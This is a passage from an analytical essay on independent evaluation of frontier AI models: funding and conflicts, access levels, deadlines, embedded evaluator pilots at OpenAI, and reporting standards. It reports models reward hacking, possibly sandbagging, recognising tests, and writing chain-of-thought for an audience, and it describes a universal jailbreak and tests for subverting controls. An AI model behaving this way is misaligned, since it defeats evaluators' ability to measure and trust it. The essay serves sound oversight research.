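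Conflict-of-interest rules handle such ties less well than they handle money. Apollo Research can remove an employee who owns shares in a company from an evaluation of that company, but it would be much harder to remove everyone who has a friend there or vaguely hopes to work there. METR promises to disclose the conflicts it can't remove, and both of its reports disclosed its need for good relationships with developers. Readers then know the pressure exists, but not how much it changed the text.

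### Testing without the developer's permission

An evaluator can avoid the problem of access by testing models that are already public, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen. This is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Other models are available only through the developer's service, so researchers must accept its terms and may lose their accounts for breaking them.

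Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and four colleagues, describes how these terms can prevent safety research. Researchers often need to jailbreak a model, or get around its safeguards, to find out whether it will help with something dangerous. Companies' policies prohibited researchers from doing this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Researchers who broke such rules risked a ban or a lawsuit. Some companies rewarded people who found security flaws, but few encouraged safety research in a similar way.

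Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers offer a safe harbour, which would protect researchers from bans and legal action when they test the developers' models in good faith. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection, through company policies, established norms for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for the same in AI.

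The researchers reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection as of February 2025, though individual companies' terms may have changed since. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Stanford HAI describes their progress as uneven.

In one respect, a safe harbour would do more for independence than a ban on fees, because a protected researcher would not need to stay on good terms with the developer. It would also let many more people take part, including academics with no prospect of a contract or an invitation. But if the developer alone decided who was acting in good faith, it could still exclude its harshest critics.

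Safe harbours would also protect research only on models that outsiders can use. They would not have given METR the information it needed about agents inside four companies, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Researchers would still need money to pay for their own tokens.

### Does voluntary evaluation mainly serve developers?

Under a voluntary system, a developer gets expert testing, often for free, and can mention it in a system card. Reassuring results give the developer credibility. If the results are worrying, it can usually still release the model and decline to invite the same evaluator next time. The ControlAI adviser's essay concludes from this that evaluation is harmful and that donors should stop funding it.

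The first of the essay's three main arguments is that evaluation can reduce risk only if somebody must act on the results. Apollo's explanation of how its work would help assumed that regulations would require outside audits and a response to alarming findings. The essay's author argues that no such regulation exists. The author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. On this view, evaluation also diverts money and talent from campaigns for the laws that would make it useful.

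The second argument is that developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evaluators instead let development go ahead until someone demonstrates a danger. The UK institute says that its tests are not comprehensive and are not meant to designate any system as safe, but people may still assume a system is safe if an evaluator raises no alarm.

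The third claim is that evaluators are not independent, because developers control their access, its timing and the terms of confidentiality. The essay cites anonymous insiders who say they would lose access if they publicly opposed a developer, but nobody can check these accounts. METR's disclosures are better evidence, though they support a milder version of the claim, in which evaluators publish criticism but make concessions to developers.

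Several readers of the essay replied to the first argument by pointing to existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. Illinois has since gone further. MINT Research reports that a law signed there in July 2026 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028. AVERI endorsed the bill, so at least one organisation in this field has supported regulation instead of replacing it. The Illinois law does not settle the matter, because an audit requirement does not oblige developers to stop when the results are bad.

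Defenders also argue that lawmakers are more likely to require evaluations if competent evaluators and workable methods already exist. One commenter compared this with the history of American drug regulation. The government did not require manufacturers to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until 1962, after a disaster caused public outcry and earlier laws laid the groundwork. The comparison supports building expertise early, but it also suggests that expertise alone may not be enough to change the law.

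The argument about the burden of proof is harder to answer. One reader replied that, in countries such as the United States and Britain, an activity is legal until someone persuades lawmakers to restrict it, so critics of AI need evidence whether or not that is fair. This is a good reason to produce evidence, but it doesn't show that developers deserve the benefit of the doubt. An evaluator could report its results and also argue that developers should have to prove their models safe. METR does not go that far in the Frontier Risk Report, though it calls for periodic outside assessment of companies' internal AI use to become an industry standard.

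We don't know whether voluntary evaluation has helped or delayed stronger rules, because we can't observe what lawmakers would have done without it. It has clearly given them more information. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face attack, and without the outside investigation the public would have had to rely on OpenAI and its victim for the details.

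Even critics of the voluntary system may want to keep the evaluators. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. They called for a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony and could also work with outside experts like METR.

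## How do time, access and scope affect rigour?

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still reach the wrong conclusion. It may choose an unsuitable test, run out of time, or have no access to the stage of development where the danger arose. In pre-deployment evaluations, the developer controls most of these conditions, whether or not it pays the evaluator.

### Matching the test to the claim

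The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators distinguishes three kinds of claims: what a model can do at its best, which of several models does better, and how well safeguards resist attack.

To measure a model's best performance, the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would plausibly have. To compare models, the evaluator should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each one, as METR does for its time horizons. When METR expanded its task suite and moved to different testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup so that nobody would mistake a change in its methods for a change in the models.

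People testing safeguards should be as determined as the attackers they stand in for. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They then used Codex to build a harness that preserved the pattern when the safeguards blocked them and applied it across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A team that only typed prompts by hand might have rated the same safeguards fairly strong.

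OpenAI adds that testers with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. This is correct, though OpenAI, as a developer, has an interest in saying so. Evaluators can address the risk of overstatement by setting the budget before testing, based on the kind of attacker they have in mind.

The playbook leaves open how to test for misalignment, which depends on what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A stronger harness isn't necessarily better for these tests, because letting a model work for longer may also change the kinds of misbehaviour that appear.

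### What a bigger budget changes

In the UK institute's cyberattack exercises, results kept improving as the token budget grew tenfold. So even an independent evaluator can understate a model's ability if it can't afford enough tokens.

A low success rate can also mislead if attempts are cheap. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. As a hypothetical example, if an attempt costs $200 and succeeds 4 percent of the time, an attacker can expect to pay $5,000 per success, which many criminal groups could afford.

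### Checking what a score means

Reading the transcripts can change an evaluation's result substantially, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the model's raw success rate implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting them.

Other problems distort capability scores too, and not all in the same direction:

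| Problem | Usual effect on a capability score | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Whether successful runs did the intended work |
| Contamination (the model has seen the questions or can look up the answers) | Too high | Whether the model can reproduce details of a task before attempting it |
| Refusals | Too low | How many attempts failed because the model declined the task |
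| Broken problems, such as tasks with missing files or wrong answer keys | Usually too low | Whether the task has a solution that the scorer accepts |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | Too low | Whether the score falls when the model has a reason to do badly |

Sandbagging is especially hard to rule out. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for it in a situation where the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to make it unlearn skills. The model still answered everything correctly in both versions of a question-and-answer test, and scored 99.6 percent on a third task. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52 percent of the samples with this incentive to underperform, and in none of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may have scored well because it had no inclination to sandbag, or because it recognised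 the test, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Apollo Research had only three days to investigate a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. It used six environments designed to provoke deception or sabotage. Astra's rate of falsified data labels was 0.17 percent, against 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo considered this low rate weak evidence, partly because Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in up to 51 percent of samples.

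A rough calculation helps to show what the worry is. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then:

misbehaviour rate when unaware = observed rate / share of runs in which the model was unaware

If Astra was aware only when it said so, it was unaware in at least 49 percent of runs, and its rate when unaware was at most about 0.35 percent. That is still tiny next to 36 percent. To hide a rate as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's, Astra would have had to recognise the test in about 99.5 percent of runs, usually without mentioning it. (This assumes that Apollo's percentages for awareness and falsified labels describe the same kind of run.)

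So the awareness that Apollo could observe explains little of the improvement. The main uncertainty is whether Astra recognised the test without saying so, or had learned to behave well in anything resembling a test. An evaluator could investigate both possibilities with more realistic scenarios and careful comparisons between them, but would struggle to design, run and check such experiments in three days.

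Even with more time, a model's awareness of being tested is hard to measure. When OpenAI ran Apollo's evaluations on a model that had finished a stage of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning (training through rewards), the model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Awareness can make a model look worse as well as better because, as OpenAI points out, a model can recognise an alignment test and still misjudge what the test rewards. It may conclude, for example, that it should follow dangerous instructions.

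Apollo gives no reason in its list of evaluations for refusing to assess a checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Opus 4.6. The two problems it had with Astra would have been reason enough, though it may have had other reasons. By refusing, Apollo avoided putting its name on a weak result, but the public learned almost nothing about the model from the exercise.

Apollo's October evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had two further problems. Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors but spoke more often about being tested. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", so it sometimes wrote its reasoning for an audience. If a model does this regularly, its chain of thought becomes a much less reliable guide to what it is doing. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage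 AI research, which left Apollo less sure of the upper limit of that ability. A short engagement doesn't give an evaluator enough time to replace tests that have become too easy.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Short deadlines weaken reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones. A few clear transcripts can establish that a model does something, but an evaluator needs many runs that resemble real use to show that it rarely does. Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and still found evidence that the model sandbagged and was strongly aware of being evaluated.

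The number of runs grows quickly as the behaviour gets rarer. If a model misbehaves in a proportion p of independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one case in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an evaluator needs about 3/p runs, where p is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a single run. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs, the evaluator needs about 30,000 runs, while a developer whose agents do millions of tasks would encounter it hundreds of times. Someone then has to check the runs for misbehaviour that an automated scorer missed.

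### How long evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testing periods that range from less than a week to more than 20 business days, as well as cases with no access before release. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but evaluators often get only days.

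According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing attack methods to find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build a harness to suit the model or repeat failed runs. With more time, they can do all of this and resample their results to see how stable they are.

Charnock and colleagues drew on public evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Their account of how evaluators work is sensible, but it doesn't measure how much each extra week improves an evaluation. A direct test would give some teams three days and comparable teams 20 days with the same model, then compare their conclusions.

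Longer evaluation periods may force the developer to delay a release and assign staff to oversee the work. They can also make an evaluation less relevant. A developer may change its model considerably during 20 business days, so the evaluator may finish a thorough study of a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues note that a short deadline is convenient for the developer and can still give outsiders some confidence, though the outsiders need to know how short it was.

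### How deeply evaluators can look

Charnock and colleagues treat time as one part of access, along with what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. They combine these into three access levels (AL) and match the levels to three standards that the European code mentions but doesn't define.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use | Standard in the code |
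|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal signals and fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | Releases with a significant jump in capability | State of the art |
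| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal states and training signals | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the evaluation | More innovative processes |

Deeper access can save time. Grey-box access may include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Evaluators can use these to estimate how often a model would give a certain answer. With only black-box access, they would have to ask the same question many times. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

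More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with a complete description of the training data may still miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) if it can't look inside the model. Similarly, hundreds of pages of internal results don't help an evaluator much if it has to reach a conclusion within a few days.

White-box access may become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research argues that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from observing behaviour, and that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access. White-box access could let them check a model's internal states for signs that it recognises a test, instead of relying on what it writes. Methods for reading these states are still imperfect, so the evidence would be better but not conclusive.

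Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. Outsiders with log-probabilities can work out some details of a model's size and architecture, and white-box access makes it easier to copy parts of the model. Leaked notes on how to get round a model's safeguards would help criminals. An evaluator that works for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with restricted interfaces, on-site work, temporary accounts and records of what each evaluator opened. Other industries already use many of these measures.

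Access also differs between developers, which makes their models harder to compare. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI lab. The researchers had full access to the reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's. If evaluators can't read a model's reasoning, the model may appear less aware of being tested simply because they have fewer chances to notice signs of that awareness.

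### What research time adds

Some questions about a test are independent of the model being evaluated. The most basic is whether the test predicts anything that matters.

In August 2024, Apollo reported how GPT-4o performed on 14 tasks covering scheming, self-awareness and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe). The model reasoned well about others' beliefs when answering questions but poorly when it had to act, and Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. This inference was reasonable at the time, because a model would presumably need such abilities to scheme.

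Precursor tests measure simpler abilities that a dangerous behaviour seems to require. In July 2025, Apollo published a research note reporting that its precursor tests for scheming had limited power to predict results in its later, more direct tests. This makes a good result on a precursor test less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Apollo's conclusion about GPT-4o was wrong. Apollo could discover this only by re-examining its methods once it had a second set of tests for comparison. Such work benefits every later evaluation, but it is of little use to a developer waiting to release a model.

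A study Apollo published in July 2026 bears more directly on the Astra result. Apollo investigated whether models that visibly misbehave less are becoming aligned or getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. It found that the reinforcement learning developers use in production increases reward-seeking. This is a reason to be cautious about a sudden drop in misbehaviour, although it doesn't establish which explanation is right for Astra.

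The reward-seeking study was joint work with OpenAI and tracked how models changed during reinforcement learning. Outsiders with only the finished model could not easily have done this. Good research may therefore need close cooperation with a developer as well as freedom from its release schedule.

### Moving evaluators inside the developer

Embedded evaluation is an attempt to give outside evaluators both time and access. They work inside a developer for months, with access close to that of its staff, and report publicly on what they find.

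The case for embedding evaluators within AI developers rests mainly on the limits of testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

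Apollo stands to gain from demand for this service. But METR, which takes no fees, has also argued that models can be dangerous before their public release, and OpenAI's experience supports this. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. OpenAI's staff presumably had all the access they needed, so access to a model does not guarantee that evaluators will ask the right questions, and they also need to see how people use it.

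Apollo Research proposes that third parties carry out training-run assessments. The evaluator would examine how a developer turned a partly trained model into the released one, by reviewing intermediate checkpoints, examples of the model's behaviour during training, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. This could reveal that the model learned to hide a behaviour, whereas a test of the final version would show only that the behaviour no longer appeared.

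### The Apollo pilot at OpenAI

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public and Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to its systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

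Apollo's is the most fully described of the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and will examine four claims that, in Apollo's view, a developer must be able to make with confidence:

- training did not reward subversion
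- strong tests do not provoke it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it

For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, computing power and conversations with researchers. That is far more access than Apollo had with Astra, and four months is about 40 times as long as Apollo had.

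But the access is narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees on a list approved by OpenAI. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that talking with employees helps evaluators learn what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

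Apollo itself does not think the terms meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in early December that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, the scope is too narrow to support the claims. Evidence from that part could show that training rewarded subversion there, but not that it never did so elsewhere. The claim about internal use is even broader, because a single attempt anywhere in the company would disprove it.

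Apollo has negotiated fairly strong rights to report these limits. It will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.

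Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns from talking to employees. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule fairly protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that outsiders most need from insiders.

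Apollo normally charges, so OpenAI probably pays for Apollo's pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which makes its pilot a useful comparison.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
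| Payment | Probably a fee | None, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| OpenAI's control over the work | Sets the scope of access and approves which employees may talk freely | Approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI may request redactions; claims from employees need confirmation | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
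| Right to describe the limits | Yes | Yes |

Transluce refused payment but did not get wider access than the paid organisation, and it has less time. It may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because outsiders have no other way to learn about them. But it will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access there too. The two organisations proposed different work, so we can't attribute the differences in their terms to the fee.

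In its pilot, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns. It will have checkpoints, examples from training and tests, and monitoring records. Because METR's question is about that run, the scope is less limiting than it would be for a broader question.

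### The risk of growing too close

Evaluators who spend months inside a company learn how its systems work, but this can also strengthen existing personal ties between evaluators and developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually limit how soon someone may move from one organisation to another.

Apollo's history with OpenAI creates another problem, because the two have already worked together to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and Apollo must now judge whether OpenAI's training encouraged subversion. Apollo did not design OpenAI's whole training process, so the conflict of interest is much milder than when an accountant audits its own consulting work. Still, if Apollo found that the methods had failed, this could reflect badly on research it helped to produce. Its experience is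 also a good reason to choose it, since few outsiders know enough about the subject to recognise a subtle failure.

Goodfire's arrangement is closer to ordinary technical help. Its researchers will analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay separate. But helping a developer improve its model is different from telling the public whether the model is safe, even when the same people could do both.

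### Deadlines with and without a fee

The clearest evidence that deadlines constrain evaluators independently of payment comes from the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo and the publicly funded UK institute both had less than a week with the model, so public funding did not protect the institute from the release schedule. One case can't prove that payment never gets an evaluator more time.

Money can help an evaluator use a short period better, by hiring more people to read transcripts and buying a larger token budget. But some steps have to happen in sequence. If running a test, reading the results and correcting the test takes two working days, an evaluator can complete one cycle in three days and ten in 20. Extra staff would speed up the reading, but they could do little to shorten a task that takes the model a whole day.

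An evaluator can also avoid release deadlines by choosing work that doesn't depend on a launch, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report. This requires developers to cooperate between releases, when they have less need for results to cite. Donations help because they can pay staff during months when no developer has ordered a test. They also let an evaluator keep studying a public model long after its developer has lost interest.

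Payment may still affect how an evaluator responds to a deadline that is too short. An evaluator that needs the fee has a reason to accept three days when it wants 20, and then to play down the limits of what it could establish. Apollo accepted three days with Astra but did not play down the limits.

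## Can outsiders check and repeat the results?

Apollo told readers how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra, and METR told them not to rely on its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers knew about these weaknesses only because the evaluators disclosed them. Another team might find problems that the evaluator missed or played down, but it would need enough material to check the work.

### Three ways to check a result

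The easiest check is to rerun the evaluator's code on the model's saved answers and see whether it produces the published score. This catches mistakes in scoring and arithmetic. A more demanding check is to give the same model the same tasks again, with the same harness and settings, which shows how much of the score was luck. Outsiders can also try to reach the same conclusion with different tasks or scoring, which is the best way to find out whether the original test was misleading.

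The format of a test can change how two models compare. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test that asks for one correct answer per question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59 percent, so o3 seemed no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

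This case shows that a repeatable result can still mislead. Anyone who had repeated OpenAI's test exactly would probably have found no difference again, but scores on the easier format may have been close to the highest it could usefully measure. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

Secrecy and the withdrawal of old models affect the three checks differently:

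| What outsiders lack | Rerun the code on saved answers | Repeat the test on the same model | Reach the conclusion by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks, which are secret | Usually impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| The model version, which the developer has withdrawn | Possible | Impossible | Possible only with another version |
| The report, which is confidential | Impossible | Impossible in practice, because the settings are unknown | Possible, but with no published conclusion to compare |

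Even a team with everything it needs to repeat an evaluation may get a different score. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, partly because of how the provider batches requests. Two companies that host the same model may also give it different context lengths or store its numbers at different levels of precision, which can affect its capabilities. The network therefore advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and of any AI judge's scoring, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings.

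Outsiders also need to know which model the evaluator tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may have reasons to keep this vague. The version that does best in an evaluation may not be the one customers find most useful, so a developer could submit one and release the other. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. This would take little effort, but someone would still have to verify that the developer used the identifiers honestly.

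### What OpenAI lets outside assessors publish

An evaluator under contract may not be free to release the material outsiders need to check and repeat its results. The contract excerpts from OpenAI require approval before publication and count the evaluator's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. Under some agreements, OpenAI apparently owns the work and licenses it back to the evaluator for research and education.

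OpenAI says it reviews drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. METR understood the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report to be a check for confidential material only. A review for accuracy can catch errors, especially when the developer knows the system better than the evaluator does, but it also lets the developer dispute an unwelcome interpretation before anyone else has read it.

Evaluation details may remain confidential even after a model is released. One excerpt lets researchers include results from a generally available version in non-commercial publications, but not results from versions that OpenAI never released. Pre-deployment evaluations often use such versions, so their logs could remain confidential long after the launch. The same excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.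 The excerpts appear to come from more than one agreement, so a particular evaluator may face only some of these terms.

Evaluators publish under these rules. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 as work published after OpenAI reviewed it. But a published report may leave out the tasks and logs another team would need to check it.

Anthropic and Google have made commitments about what reviewers can see and what the developer may record, whereas OpenAI's excerpts also govern what evaluators may publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's April 2026 safety policy promises public risk reports with as few redactions as possible, and private versions for outside reviewers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing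 and Lum of Google DeepMind, 2026) states that contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements have long kept evaluators' prompts confidential.

### What reporting standards ask for

A detailed report can make up for some of the missing material, because readers can at least judge whether the method was sensible. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It asks for:

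- the threat the test concerns and an example question
- how the testers built and graded the test
- the exact model version, its active safeguards and the elicitation methods
- average or best scores, with the number of runs and the uncertainty
- a human score for comparison, or a reason for not having one
- how the results led to the conclusion about risk

Under the last group of questions, a report should say what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If publishing a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer should show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

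STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a report on a badly designed test could still score well if the developer described the test fully. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate a result that depends on a private model, harness or test.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to payment and independence. An audit card states who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access, time and money they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also lists the conditions under which the findings expire, such as further training of the model. A reader can then see, for example, that an evaluator was paid and had three days to do the work.

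The international network of government institutes, also called the AAIMES Network, asks evaluators of all kinds to state their purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest in its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that answers 87 correctly is not clearly better. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question might show which is better, but outsiders can do this only if the evaluator releases the individual results.

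The network wants openness to be the default, with different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could see more sensitive material, and the developer would learn about specific weaknesses so it could fix them. This makes sense for jailbreaks, because publishing every detail would give people instructions for misuse.

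### How published reports measure up

Reed and colleagues used STREAM's 23 criteria to assess three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time. Sixteen criteria were each fully or partly met by at least one report, and eight of these were fully met for at least one test. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and saying what would prove the conclusion wrong.

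No test came close to meeting every criterion that at least one report had met. The best-documented test in the Gemini report fully or partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. In OpenAI's report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met eight of 22. The developers could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

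All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard. They reduced the risk of mistakes by having two people score most tests separately and sending the results to the companies for comment. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores provide a baseline but can't be used to judge whether the standard has changed developers' behaviour.

Outside evaluators also disclosed little about payment and selection. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, and only three gave any information on how the organisation chose the auditors, or on the auditors' conflicts of interest or contracts. Even these three mostly described the people who supplied human scores for comparison. All seven reports from METR, Apollo and government institutes scored zero on this point. Only seven of the 20 reports described the evaluators'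 access and resources, and none stated when its findings would expire. METR has since become much more open about its terms, as its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face attack show.

A much larger survey suggests that the problem extends well beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. For tests of agents, the record never included the plan the agent worked under or the limits on its run.

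In 180 cases where developers and outsiders both reported results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none. Some of the gap may come from the database, which draws partly on leaderboards and could miss settings that a developer gave elsewhere, though a reader would have to find those settings too.

Few people seem to repeat each other's tests. The survey found that 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Of 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the survey's 5 percent threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Others probably reflect different settings, but nobody can tell which settings mattered if the reports omit them.

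### Open tests and private tests

Anyone can repeat a published test and check its questions for errors, but the questions can also end up in the text that companies gather from the internet to train models. This contamination can happen by accident. A 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gain more from it.

A private test set resists this kind of leakage, but readers have to trust its questions and grading. For example, outsiders could not easily have found the errors that Epoch AI corrected in FrontierMath, because they could not see its private questions.

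Private questions can also leak during the test. If an evaluator uses the developer's API, the questions arrive on the developer's computers as readable text. Bucknall and colleagues give this as a reason why o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and not on the fully hidden version. A developer may promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check this.

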